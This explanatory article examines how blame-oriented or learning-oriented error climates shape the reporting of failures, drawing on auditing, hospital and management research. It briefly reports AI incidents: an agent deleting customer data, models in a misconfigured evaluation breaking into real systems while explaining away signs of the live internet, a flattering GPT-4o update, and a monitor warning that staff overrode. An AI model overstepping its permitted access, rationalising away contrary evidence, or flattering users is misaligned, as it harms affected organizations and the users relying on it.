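# How organizations' responses to AI failures shape what gets reported

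## What AI failures are and how news of them travels

Failure reporting means that people who notice something has gone wrong tell others who can act on it. In artificial intelligence (AI), the failure may be a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, a test that staff set up badly, or a product that a company should not have released. Psychologists and management scholars have long studied how organizations treat errors. Much of that work is about how the reaction people expect, whether blame or an interest in learning, changes what they report. Most of the controlled evidence comes from auditing, medicine and aviation. The evidence about AI companies is mainly individual cases, many described by the companies themselves.

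The organizations in these cases are developers, deployers or both. A developer trains an AI model, the program at the core of an AI system, which gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules that someone wrote. A deployer uses a model in its own work or products, as a bank does when it puts a chatbot on its website.

### Failures of behaviour, of testing and of judgement

An AI failure happens when an AI system does not behave as people intended, or when the work of building, training, testing or running it does not go as they intended, whether or not this causes harm. The fault may also lie in a decision to release the system.

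One failure of behaviour happened at the company PocketOS. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, described how an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, had deleted three months of customer data in nine seconds. Crane blamed the tools, including the coding program Cursor and the model Claude Opus. Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault") that much of the internet blamed Crane.

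A clear example of a mistake in testing comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The company was testing how well its models could hack, using exercises built by an outside partner. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Models then broke into the real systems of three organizations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

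In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses. Automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update early seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway, began to withdraw it within days, and called the launch "the wrong call" in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

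Real cases can fit more than one of these categories. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, but after a longer investigation it concluded that the models had also behaved badly, by explaining away evidence that they were on the real internet and continuing the task regardless of harm. The GPT-4o update involved a bad decision, but OpenAI had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably favoured agreeable answers.

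The category of a failure matters for reporting because it suggests who is at fault. A tester who reports strange model behaviour accuses nobody in particular. Reporting a badly configured test may mean accusing a teammate or admitting one's own mistake, and objecting to a release means questioning a superior's judgement. These probably don't all feel equally safe to say, although none of the accounts above tested this.

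### Errors, incidents and near misses

*Organizational Error Management Culture and Its Impact on Performance* (van Dyck, Frese and colleagues, 2005) distinguishes errors from violations in organizations generally. An error is an unintended departure from a plan, goal or standard, and a violation is an intended one. An engineer who disables a safety check by mistyping a setting has made an error, while one who switches it off to meet a deadline has committed a violation. The threat of punishment can do more to deter the second engineer, because the first never meant to depart from the plan.

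An incident is a failure that caused harm or crossed a boundary it should not have. A near miss is a failure that could have caused harm but did not. If an AI agent tries to delete a customer database and a permission setting stops it, that is a near miss. Without the setting, it would have been an incident. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) adds the term hazard for a state of the system that could lead to an incident under the wrong conditions. In this example, the hazard is that the agent has access to live customer data.

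Official definitions are narrower, and they differ from one another. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts an event as an AI incident only if it leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls events that could plausibly lead to an incident "AI hazards", as Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) explain in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection to which anyone can submit cases, accepts "near harm" as well as harm. The European Union's AI Act requires reports only of "serious incidents", in which harm has already happened. California's law on advanced models, SB 53, also mostly requires actual harm, but it includes cases where a model deceives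 its own developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. New York has adopted California's definition. The deletion that a permission setting blocked could therefore enter the public database, but European law would not require anyone to report it.

Definitions of this kind affect what people write down. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) checked whether hospitals had recorded harm events that its own reviews had found among patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. The hospitals had missed half of them, according to *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. In many of the missed cases, staff did not think the event counted as harm or said that recording it was not standard practice, often because the hospital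 defined harm narrowly.

### Preventing errors and managing them

Error prevention means trying to stop errors from happening. Error management means detecting errors quickly once they have happened, talking about them, limiting the damage and learning from them. Van Dyck and colleagues give as examples of error management the undo function in software, the containment shell around a nuclear reactor, and airline pilots' habit of checking one another's actions in the cockpit. They recommend both approaches but object to relying on prevention alone, because nobody can eliminate error entirely and an organization that only tries to avoid errors has fewer chances to learn from those it makes.

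Error management depends on people talking about errors, but they have reasons to stay quiet. They suspect that others will attribute an error to incompetence or a character flaw, and almost any error looks avoidable in hindsight. Some organizations encourage people to talk about errors. Van Dyck and colleagues mention an American consulting firm that throws a party whenever a project fails, and a German chief executive who keeps a "golden book" of errors. Many other organizations punish errors, so they hear about fewer of them.

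Error climate is the shared perception, within a team or organization, of how errors are treated there. "Culture" also covers deeper norms, though researchers admit the two are hard to tell apart, and they measure both mainly with questionnaires. People in a blame-oriented climate expect to be punished or lose standing when they make mistakes, while those in a learning-oriented climate discuss, analyse and correct errors without routine punishment.

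Psychological safety, a related idea, is a team's shared belief that its members can admit errors or raise concerns without being punished or humiliated. Unlike error climate, it does not include what the team does with those admissions, so a team may feel safe admitting errors and still do nothing useful with them. It also covers concerns about things that have not yet gone wrong, which error climate does not.

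### The path of a report

*Error reporting in organizations* (Zhao and Olivera, 2006) divides an individual's part in reporting into three phases: detecting the error, assessing the situation and choosing how to respond. Further steps follow within the organization, because a report can reach a team leader and go no further. Passing it up to people with the authority to stop or change the work is called escalation.

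The table lists who is usually involved at each step. Red teams are people inside or outside a company who try to make a model fail, to find its weaknesses before others do.

| Step | At a developer | At a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| A failure occurs | In training, testing, internal use or a released product | In staff's daily work or a service to customers |
| Someone notices it | Researchers, testers, red teams, staff who watch automated monitors, outside evaluators, users | The employee using the system, a customer, technical staff |
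| Someone judges it worth reporting | The person who noticed, or an engineer on call | The employee, perhaps after asking a colleague |
| Someone tells a superior | To a team leader or a safety or security team | To a line manager or the technology department |
| The superior passes it on | To research heads, executives or whoever approves releases | To senior managers, legal or risk staff |
| The organization tells outsiders | Affected parties, customers, regulators, the public | The developer, customers, regulators |

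Developers use software to detect many AI failures. Sidhu and colleagues describe filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs as people use it, slower programs that re-examine whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs. But an analysis they cite found that people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services. People also have to judge what the software flags. When a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity by AI agents during a test in June 2026, on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

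News of a failure has a longer path from a deployer, because it may have to cross a company boundary before it reaches anyone who can repair the model. The deployer's employees see what the system does to customers or to the work, but they usually cannot see how the developer trained the model, let alone change it. The developer knows how it trained the model but sees less of its effects. Sidhu and colleagues point out that signs of trouble may be scattered among partner companies, cloud providers and the makers of products built on the model, and that no single organization sees them all.

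Organizations can also fail at the last step, reporting an event externally, even when rules require it. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* examined 94 harm events that hospitals had recorded in their own systems. State rules or those of CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, required the hospitals to report 15 of these externally, and they reported five.

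### Why a count of reports can mislead

A simple formula shows how these losses add up:

R = N × p(noticed) × p(judged reportable) × p(told)

N is the number of failures in a given period, and R is the number of reports that reach a superior. Each p is the share of failures that pass a step, out of those that passed the previous one. The following example uses invented numbers for two teams.

| | Team A | Team B |
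|---|---|---|
| Failures (N) | 100 | 60 |
| Noticed | 50 (p = 0.5) | 42 (p = 0.7) |
| Judged reportable | 40 (p = 0.8) | 33.6 (p = 0.8) |
| Told to a superior (R) | 10 (p = 0.25) | 30.24 (p = 0.9) |

A manager who sees only the bottom row will think Team B has three times as many failures as Team A, when it has 40% fewer. Dividing Team B's figures by Team A's gives 0.6 for failures, 1.4 for noticing, 1 for judging and 3.6 for telling, which multiply to about 3. Team B's greater willingness to report failures more than offsets its having fewer of them. Superiors are unaware of 90 failures in Team A and about 30 in Team B. Amy Edmondson, a scholar of organizations, observed a similar pattern in hospital teams in the 1990s.

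Suppose the manager now reprimands Team B for its numbers, and the team's p(told) falls to 0.25, the same as Team A's. Reports drop from about 30 to about 8, which looks like an improvement of more than 70%, but the team is having as many failures as before.

The probabilities of noticing a failure and of judging it to be one can be low in real organizations too. Gold, Gronewold and Salterio (2010), in *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator*, note that auditors reviewing one another's working papers rarely find more than half of the errors that researchers have planted there. Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries* reports that staff had not considered 46% of the events that hospitals missed to be harm. Neither figure comes from an AI company, and there is no reason to expect the same values there.

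An organization's response to failure can change every term in the formula. Punishment most obviously lowers p(told). Open discussion can raise p(noticed), because colleagues learn where errors tend to occur and watch for them. A manager who thanks people for reporting near misses probably leads them to consider more kinds of events reportable.

N can also change, in either direction. Van Dyck and colleagues argue that fear of blame adds strain, which may cause further errors, and that shared knowledge of past errors helps people avoid repeating them. Both effects would reduce failures in a learning-oriented team, but the researchers also expect such a team to experiment more, and experiments can go wrong. *Errors in Organizations*, a 2016 review of the research, cites a finding by Katz-Navon and colleagues that a high priority on safety, combined with a strong climate of active learning,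 was associated with more errors. A rise in reports after a change of policy could therefore mean more candour, more failures, or both.

The formula also treats all failures alike, so a team could report every trivial fault, conceal the few that would embarrass it, and still have a high average p(told).

Public counts have the same weakness. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) examined the AI Incident Database as it stood in May 2024, when it held 657 incidents. Reporting was voluntary and unrewarded, and four named people had submitted about half of the entries. If one of them had stopped submitting, the database would have shown fewer incidents even though just as many had occurred.

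To learn whether failures have become rarer, someone has to estimate N without relying on reports. Auditing researchers do this by planting errors, and the hospital inspectors did it by reviewing cases themselves. AI developers can also keep and search transcripts, which are detailed logs of what a model did. Anthropic found its three break-ins by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. It later disclosed that the search had overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in.

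## How blame-oriented and learning-oriented cultures are measured

A common questionnaire for measuring error climate comes from van Dyck and colleagues, who adapted an earlier one about how individuals deal with their own errors. They reworded its statements to describe an organization, then asked managers to rate from 1 to 5 how well each applied to people there in general. The answers fell into two groups, which they named error management culture and error aversion culture.

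### The two scales

In an error management culture, people manage errors as an everyday practice, which includes helping colleagues when something has gone wrong. Van Dyck and colleagues think talking about errors is probably the most important part, because it makes the rest easier. For example, if colleagues know that someone is writing a complicated piece of software, they can offer help where mistakes are likely. An error that someone catches early also tends to do less damage.

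Error aversion culture combines strain (stress, embarrassment and fear about errors) with covering errors up. The table paraphrases some of the statements, grouped by topic.

| Scale | Topic | Statement, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Error management (17 statements) | Learning | Our mistakes show us what we could do better |
| | Analysis | When something goes wrong, people look for the cause |
| | Correction | People put errors right immediately |
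| | Help | Someone who can't fix an error alone goes to a colleague |
| | Sharing | People tell others about their errors so that others can avoid them |
| Error aversion (11 statements) | Strain | Many people here are afraid of getting things wrong |
| | Covering up | Hiding a mistake has its benefits |
| | Covering up | Anyone who owns up to a mistake is inviting trouble |

None of the 17 error management statements is about telling a superior about errors. One is about volunteering an error to others, and three are about getting help from colleagues. A firm whose teams quietly fix their own errors could therefore score well even if senior managers hear about few of them. The error aversion scale is more relevant to reporting, since six of its 11 statements are about concealing errors or the risks of admitting them.

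The two scales were only weakly related in the Dutch firms that the researchers surveyed. Their correlation was −0.20, where −1 would mean that one always falls as the other rises and 0 that they are unrelated. A company's staff may analyse errors thoroughly and still dread making them, or they may neither dread errors nor analyse them. Calling a company simply "blame-oriented" or "learning-oriented" hides these combinations.

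Neither scale has a question directly about punishment. Van Dyck and colleagues noticed this gap when they interviewed 16 managers at eight of the Dutch firms about recent errors. One firm had printed three million letters whose addresses did not line up with the envelope windows, and another had needed 17 temporary workers but hired 17 from each of two agencies. To sort the managers' remarks, the researchers needed two categories that the questionnaire lacked, one for empathy and one for blame and punishment. Managers who described more error management tended to describe less blame (a correlation of −0.64), although this comes from only 13 interviews.

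The interviews also included an example of covering up mistakes. Some workers at a retail company left off the identification code they were supposed to stamp on their work, so that nobody could tell who had made a mistake. Only one of the 16 managers said that their organization had an explicit approach to errors, and that approach was prevention. A few companies do have an explicit approach. BMW's mission statement, for example, suggested that employees should solve the problem instead of looking for the guilty party.

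Lee and Wo (2022), in *Learning from mistakes climate scale*, developed another questionnaire, which also covers how far an organization tolerates mistakes, and tested it on 554 Malaysian employees recruited through social media. Psychological safety has its own questionnaires, and *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety*, which covers 217 studies, reports little consensus on how to measure it. Two studies that both report a "good" climate can therefore have measured different things.

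### What the company surveys found

Van Dyck and colleagues studied whether firms with a stronger error management culture performed better as businesses. They did not count the errors employees made, noticed or reported.

For their first study, the researchers approached 300 Dutch companies with 100 to 500 employees, in industries from construction to banking, and got enough answers from 65. About five managers per firm filled in the questionnaire, most of them just above middle management. They also rated how far the firm had achieved its main goal in the past year and how successful it was compared with similar firms. As an outside measure, the researchers used a "survivability" score from a consultancy's yearbook, which compares a firm's finances with those of firms in the same industry that became insolvent. The yearbook covered only 25 of the 65 firms, and the consultancy does not publish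 its formula.

The second study covered 47 German firms and 165 managers. The researchers used the same ratings of success and added return on assets, which measures profit relative to the capital invested in a firm. They left out the error aversion scale.

| Measure of performance | Number of firms | Correlation with error management | Correlation with error aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch managers' ratings of success | 65 | 0.34 | 0.14 (not significant) |
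| Dutch survivability score | 25 | 0.46 | 0.00 (not significant) |
| German managers' ratings of success | 47 | 0.65 | Not measured |
| German return on assets, 1998 | 47 | 0.32 | Not measured |

All four correlations with error management were statistically significant, and the relationships held after controlling for firm size and industry. The highest correlation, 0.65, is probably the least trustworthy because the same managers rated both the culture and the firm's success, and a manager who is happy with the company may rate both highly. The survivability score and return on assets avoid this problem.

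The researchers had suspected that error aversion would go with worse performance, but found no evidence that it did. They suggest that the scale may mix stress about errors with hiding them, since people who care about their work can feel stressed about errors without hiding any. With only 25 firms, the study also had less than a 40% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. The result does not show that fear of blame is harmless to reporting, because a firm can make money while its employees hide errors. The managers were also thinking of everyday mistakes, such as ordering the wrong supplies, and none of them mentioned an error directly related to safety.

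A more general objection is that surveys record what people think happens in an organization, and they may be wrong. Muehlfeld, Seifried and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges of failure learning and error management*, warn that self-reports can be biased and recommend combining them with other data, such as communication logs. In van Dyck and colleagues' study, managers within each firm mostly agreed about its culture, but they could all have been wrong about what junior staff did. The researchers acknowledge that rank-and-file workers might have answered differently.

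Researchers studying reporting need to know what employees perceive, because an employee who expects blame has a reason to stay quiet even if the manager would have been grateful. It is therefore important to survey the people who are likely to notice failures. An AI developer that asked only its executives about error climate could miss what its testers and engineers expect.

### Whether the culture causes the success

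People at successful firms may feel freer to talk about errors. They have more time to analyse what went wrong and less reason to look for someone to blame, so good results might produce a learning-oriented culture rather than the other way round.

Van Dyck and colleagues tried to deal with this in the German study by allowing for each firm's profitability in 1997. Error management culture still predicted profitability in 1998, but it explained only another 6% of the variation between firms. The researchers sent out the questionnaires in autumn 1998, when firms had already earned much of that year's profit, so a good year could still have influenced the answers. They calculated that raising a manufacturer's culture score by one standard deviation, a typical difference between firms, would lift its return on assets from 7.7% to 10%, but this holds only if the culture causes the profit.

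An experiment can test causation more directly, because the researchers decide which groups get which climate. In the one described in *How to induce an error management climate*, 180 students at a German university worked in 60 teams of three. The researchers assigned each team at random to one of three sets of written instructions:

- **Direct encouragement:** Try things out, be happy about errors because you can learn from them, and discuss openly what went wrong.
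- **Social norms:** The most successful teams made the most errors, and 90% of those teams discussed them openly.
- **Error avoidance:** Work carefully, because errors cost time and energy and cause stress.

Each team discussed its instructions and wrote them as a few principles on a flipchart that stayed in the room. The team then had ten minutes to build the tallest tower it could from dry spaghetti. The tower had to hold a marshmallow on top and stand for at least 30 seconds. The team had another ten minutes to build a track that would keep a marble rolling for as long as possible. The students also rated their own team on a version of the error management scale.

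Teams that received either kind of encouragement, direct or through social norms, rated their climate higher and performed better than the error-avoidance teams, with standardized effects of 0.36 for climate and 0.29 for performance. The two kinds worked about equally well. Because the instructions were assigned at random, earlier success cannot easily explain the difference in performance.

It is less certain that the instructions worked by changing the climate. The researchers' statistical analysis supports this, but the students rated their climate after doing the tasks, and a team that had just built a tall tower may have remembered its discussions more favorably. The study also had no group without instructions about errors. Warnings against errors may have made teams perform worse than usual, although the researchers argue that most people try to avoid errors anyway.

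The student teams also lacked much of what makes reporting difficult at work, such as a boss, a shared history and a career at stake. When a tower fell, everyone saw it, so nobody had to decide whether to report it. A badly configured AI test may not be so visible, and the person who discovers it may be the one who set it up. The researchers expect brief instructions to have less effect on an established team, which already has its own habits.

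*Inducing Error Management Culture* (Klamar, Horvath and colleagues, 2022) reports two similar experiments with less favorable results. In the first, 46 student teams ranked 15 pieces of equipment by their importance for surviving on the moon, then did the same for survival at sea. Encouraging errors raised the teams' ratings of their culture, but teams with higher ratings did not come closer to the experts' rankings. In the second, 128 online teams of American workers wrote marketing plans in a chatroom. Again there was no direct effect on performance, only an indirect one through how much team members wrote to one another.

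The type of task may explain some of the difference. A team building a tower sees each error immediately and can try again, while the ranking teams learned how far off they were only after finishing. The online experiment also included a shorter version of the encouragement that did not ask people to write down principles. It had no effect on perceived culture, which suggests that a company will achieve little by merely announcing that errors are welcome.

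A meta-analysis, which combines many studies, would give a better estimate, but none on error management culture appears to have been published between 2023 and 2026. *Effectiveness of Error Management Training* (Keith and Frese) is an older meta-analysis about training, not organizational culture. *Nursing leadership style and error management culture* (Moraca, Zaghini and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on how nurses' leaders influence the culture, but it is a scoping review, which maps a field instead of calculating an overall effect. Psychological safety has had more attention. *Psychological Safety* (Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues, 2017) pooled 136 samples, but its results do not directly apply to error management.

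### Small errors and time pressure

Van Mourik, Grohnert and Gold (2023), in *Mitigating work conditions that can inhibit learning from errors*, studied learning instead of profit. They asked auditors at two Dutch firms to describe an error they had made and to report, among other things, how much they had thought about it, whether they had analysed its cause and what they had learned. The auditors also rated their firm on both of van Dyck and colleagues' scales, and the error aversion scale was used to measure a blame climate.

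The researchers approached 247 auditors and got usable answers from 141. Another 91 gave up after reading the instructions. Some may have been busy, but if others did not want to describe an error, the sample leaves out some of the people most relevant to the study. Those who answered were recalling errors made almost ten months earlier, on average.

Auditors reported learning less from errors with small consequences. Keith, Horvath and Klamar (2020), in *The more severe the merrier*, found the same pattern when they gave students and employees written descriptions of errors. People may therefore learn little from near misses. If a permission setting stops an AI agent from deleting a database, the team loses nothing and may not ask why the agent tried. Van Dyck and colleagues consider near misses and other minor errors especially useful for learning, because they do little harm.

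Van Mourik and colleagues found that auditors who perceived a lot of blame reported learning a lot from errors, and about as much from small ones as from large ones. They had expected the opposite, that a blame climate would make people neglect small errors even more. Perhaps people take small errors more seriously when any error can get them into trouble. But the questions were about what the auditors learned themselves. Someone can learn from an error without telling anyone, so colleagues may still make the same one.

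The results on time pressure are weaker. The researchers measured it by asking auditors how much extra time they would have liked for dealing with the error. Those who perceived a fairly open climate reported more learning when they were under more pressure, but the difference between climates did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Only 97 auditors have a recorded answer, and 69 of them wanted at most 20% more time, so the study provides little evidence about severe pressure. A further analysis suggested that learning rises with time pressure up to a point and then falls.

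### Whether tolerance makes people careless

Some managers object to error management because they cannot accept faulty products. Van Dyck and colleagues reply that faulty products are consequences of errors, and that error management is meant to catch errors before they have such consequences. They find it harder to explain how a manager can punish poor performance and still tolerate errors, since people who perform badly probably make more of them. They say managers have to balance the two carefully, which is little help to a manager deciding what to do about a particular employee.

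*How to induce an error management climate* distinguishes error management from a laissez-faire approach, in which people do not care about errors or do nothing about them. Suppose an engineer finds that a test system has been connected to the internet by mistake. Laissez-faire colleagues tell the engineer not to worry and carry on with the test. Colleagues who practise error management disconnect the system, check what the model did while it was online, and warn other teams that use the same set-up. Neither group blames the engineer. On the questionnaire, a laissez-faire team should score low on both scales, so a company that measured only fear of errors could mistake indifference for a healthy climate.

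Van Dyck and colleagues recommend combining error prevention, which they call the first line of defence, with error management, which they call the second. A company can have one without the other. Muehlfeld and colleagues describe a study of an oil company that had an error management culture but lacked measures to prevent errors as it adopted new technology. An AI developer could likewise discuss every failure well and still give its agents more access than they need.

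These distinctions explain what error management is meant to be, but they don't prove that employees will avoid carelessness in practice. The student teams who were told that errors were welcome built better towers and tracks, which is some evidence against the objection. But a fallen spaghetti tower does little harm. Telling engineers to be happy about errors on a live system would be much riskier, though a company can welcome reports of errors without encouraging people to make them.

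People may also extend the tolerance of errors to deliberate rule violations. The paper on the tower experiment notes that laypeople often do not distinguish between the two. An employee who hears that errors are acceptable might decide that skipping a safety check is acceptable too, and the paper recommends studying whether encouraging errors has this effect.

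## How the expected reaction affects the decision to report

Questionnaires about error climate measure what people expect in general, but someone who finds an error has to decide whether to report that particular one. Suppose an engineer discovers that last month's safety tests of an AI model ran with the wrong settings, and that nobody else has noticed. The engineer can tell the team leader or quietly correct the settings before the next round of tests.

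### A simple model of the choice

Four quantities matter, each as the engineer expects it to be:

- **b**, the good that a report would do, such as getting the tests repeated, so far as the engineer cares about it
- **c**, the cost of admitting the error, such as a reprimand or embarrassment
- **q**, the probability that someone will find the error anyway
- **s**, the extra penalty for having concealed it

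An engineer who reports gains b and pays c. One who stays silent pays nothing if the error remains hidden and c + s if it comes out, so silence costs q(c + s) on average. Reporting is the better choice when b − c is greater than −q(c + s), which is the same as:

b + q(c + s) > c

The table works through three cases. The numbers are invented and only illustrate the logic.

| Case | b | c | s | q | b + q(c + s) | Better choice |
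|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh reaction, error unlikely to come out | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.8, less than 5 | Silence |
| Harsh reaction, error likely to come out | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 5.8, more than 5 | Report |
| Mild reaction, error unlikely to come out | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.4, more than 1 | Report |

If the company reacts harshly, an employee is better off reporting only when q is above 0.5. The company could threaten people who conceal errors, but at q = 0.1 it would have to raise s from 3 to more than 35 to make reporting the better choice. Such threats have little effect where people usually get away with concealment. Lowering c has more effect because an employee who reports is certain to incur it.

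Economists have used a similar rule to study law enforcement. In the basic model in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994), people who have done something harmful can report themselves and pay a fixed fine, or stay silent and risk a larger one. They report only if the fixed fine is no more than the larger fine multiplied by the probability of getting caught. This is the inequality above with b set to zero, except when the two amounts are equal, because only the money at stake matters in the model.

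Their analysis also addresses the worry that leniency makes people careless. In the first case in the table, an employee whose error comes out faces a total penalty of 8, and the chance of this is one in ten, so the expected penalty is 0.8. Suppose the company sets a penalty of 0.8 for people who report their errors and keeps the full 8 for those it catches. Making an error still carries an expected penalty of 0.8, so the incentive to take care is unchanged. But staying silent no longer has any advantage, and even a small b makes reporting the better choice. Kaplow and Shavell add that the authority saves money because it need not investigate people who have already come forward.

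A company would struggle to copy this exactly, because much of c consists of embarrassment and lost reputation, which a manager can't set the way a court sets a fine. The model also assumes that people know the odds and calculate, but someone who has just discovered a mistake may do neither.

### An experiment with German auditors

Gold and colleagues gave 198 auditors a choice much like the engineer's and analysed 190 of the answers. The auditors worked at one of the four largest accounting firms in Germany and had about ten months' experience on average. Auditors check companies' accounts and record their checks and calculations in working papers.

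Each participant read about a nearly finished audit of a manufacturer. While tidying the file for a last quality check, they found an error in the working papers on the client's stock. Correcting it brought the total overstatement of the client's profit to €998,000, just under the auditors' €1 million threshold for a "material" misstatement, one large enough to matter to people who rely on the accounts. The client's president had asked for no adjustments unless absolutely necessary, and the partner in charge of the audit office wanted only essential ones.

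The researchers assigned participants at random to one of eight versions of the case, which differed in three ways:

- **Climate:** In the blame office, people saw errors as signs of incompetence, and senior staff had come out of review meetings close to tears. Reporting the error would make the auditor's annual evaluation much worse. In the open office, people saw errors as part of learning, and the evaluation would not suffer unless the auditor kept making the same error.
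- **Type of error:** The mechanical error was a wrong calculation in projecting errors from a sample onto the client's whole stock. The conceptual error was that nobody had made the projection at all.
- **Who made it:** The error was either the participant's own or that of a colleague of the same rank, "Andreas Meyer".

In both climates, participants read that the reviewers had missed the error, "so maybe it was not so obvious". In the model's terms, q was low and the researchers mainly varied c. Participants then rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to report the problem to someone responsible for the audit, such as the team leader or a partner.

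| Error | Blame climate | Open climate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own, mechanical | 8.85 | 9.39 | +0.54 |
| Own, conceptual | 8.85 | 7.90 | −0.95 |
| Colleague's, mechanical | 7.51 | 8.81 | +1.30 |
| Colleague's, conceptual | 8.19 | 8.96 | +0.77 |
| All errors | 8.37 | 8.75 | +0.38 |

Climate had a small overall effect, a difference of 0.45 points after adjusting for participants' experience of reviewing other people's work. The researchers call this significant on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. On the usual two-tailed test, the p-value was 0.065, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. Participants were also slightly more willing to report their own errors than a colleague's (8.74 against 8.38), but this difference was not significant either.

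The effect of an open climate depended strongly on whose error it was. For a colleague's error, average willingness to report rose from 7.86 in the blame climate to 8.89 in the open one. For participants' own errors, the change from 8.85 to 8.63 was not significant. The researchers had predicted a larger effect for colleagues' errors, but they had also expected an open climate to make people at least slightly more willing to report their own.

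This result also fits the simple model poorly. If a blame climate mainly threatens whoever made the error, it should discourage people from reporting their own errors more than other people's. Willingness to report one's own errors may already have been so high that it had little room to rise, since a third of all participants chose the maximum of 10. Participants may also have answered as they thought a good professional should. To check for this, the researchers asked participants what their peers would do, and the answers were about the same.

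The type of error also mattered. An open climate raised willingness to report mechanical errors from 8.21 to 9.10 but did not raise willingness to report conceptual ones (8.53 and 8.41). Oddly, participants were less willing to report their own conceptual errors in the open climate than in the blame climate. This difference may be due to chance, because each of those two groups had only 25 people and the test for a three-way interaction was not significant.

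A pilot study with 176 auditors from five other firms found a clearer overall effect. Average willingness to report was lower, at 6.35, which left more room for differences to show. It was 7.01 in the open climate and 5.62 in the blame climate. The working paper gives a p-value below 0.001, but its test statistic implies one of about 0.02, which is still significant. The pilot's results differed from the main experiment's on the type of error. Climate made a difference of 2.14 points in the version with a conceptual error and 0.82 in the one with a mechanical error. Both versions also contained a second, conceptual error, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of error type.

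These figures come from the 2010 working paper. The published version, *Error Management in Audit Firms* (Gold, Gronewold and Salterio, 2014), reports the same pattern as the main experiment, though its exact numbers may differ. An open climate increased the reporting of mechanical errors and of all errors by colleagues, but not of conceptual errors in general. Salterio says in QSB Insight's *For Auditors, the Blame Game is the Losing Game* that auditors from eight firms took part, but the working paper mentions six.

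Gronewold, Gold and Salterio (2013), in *Reporting Self-Made Errors*, measured what people believed other members of an organization would do after discovering errors they had made themselves, when superiors were extremely unlikely to find out. People expected more reporting in a climate that accepted errors than in one that punished them, and the effect was stronger for conceptual errors than for errors of calculation. The low chance of detection may help explain why climate mattered even for self-made errors. When q is close to zero, staying silent carries little risk, and c has almost its full weight in the decision. But people may also be more willing to say that others would hide an error than to admit that they would do so themselves.

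The studies therefore agree that an open climate encourages reporting, but disagree on which errors it helps with most. They also asked auditors about an imaginary case, with no real error to admit or superior to face, so the auditors' stated willingness to report probably exceeds what people do at work.

### Openness in words and in practice

Gold, Wallage and van Dyck (2016), in *Learning from Errors*, came closer to real decisions by interviewing 24 Dutch auditors. Before each interview, they asked the auditor to think of a time when something had gone wrong at the firm. They avoided the word "error" because of its negative associations.

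The auditors generally approved of openness, and one partner's motto was that people should be able to report errors without being punished. But they often described less openness at their own firms. A partner said that a colleague who had pointed out and solved an error would be reprimanded, despite deserving a compliment. Another partner knew of an audit file that had sat in a cabinet for almost two years "waiting for better times" because someone was too proud to admit a mistake. A third admitted that a person's first reaction to their own error is to deny it and fight, which can delay action by several days.

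Audit firms discussed errors in training courses, but usually as anonymous or simplified examples, so auditors might hear that a certain kind of mistake happens without learning that a colleague had recently made it.

*Walking the Talk?* (Gold, Detzen and colleagues, 2022), apparently based on the same interviews, concludes that auditors speak favourably of openness but act defensively because they fear repercussions. It attributes this to firms' and regulators' heavy emphasis on preventing errors. It also argues that the profession is protecting its status, since any error by an auditor may make the public doubt the value of audits.

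There were exceptions. One partner at a small firm never got angry when an employee admitted an error, because they could then start solving it together. Another had held a workshop about making errors, and in the following weeks colleagues got in touch about similar problems of their own. A partner at one of the largest firms described a panel that discusses errors so that people can learn from them. The firm's compliance office receives a list of these errors but is told not to act on it unless something really unacceptable has happened. An auditor who does not report an error that the compliance office later discovers "has a big problem". In the model's terms, the firm has lowered c and kept s high, which is close to what Kaplow and Shavell recommend.

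The interviews are limited evidence. Fourteen of the 24 auditors volunteered after seeing a notice from their professional body, and partners were over-represented. People who volunteer to talk about errors may be more open than their colleagues, so ordinary practice could be worse than they described. The 2016 paper is also a preliminary draft, and the researchers had so far coded the interviews together instead of independently.

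Still, the gap between words and practice fits what Salterio told QSB Insight about Canada. The national offices of accounting firms all say they are open and supportive, but much depends on the partner who runs each local office. Senior management often knows which partners are "petty tyrants" and tends to leave them alone as long as their offices make money. A junior auditor estimating c will probably pay more attention to how the local partner treated the last person who made a mistake than to anything the national office has published.

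### Fear of punishment

People can have several reasons for keeping quiet about an error, and a policy that removes one may leave the others in place. The most obvious reason is fear of punishment, which can be formal, such as losing a bonus or promotion, or informal, such as a humiliating meeting.

Some of the punishment that auditors fear comes from outside their firms, so a kind superior can't remove it. One manager told Gold and colleagues of being alarmed by an email saying that the Dutch regulator might inspect certain files. The manager wasn't aware of having done anything wrong, but expected to be "beaten with a stick" if something came out. Others feared newspaper coverage more than fines.

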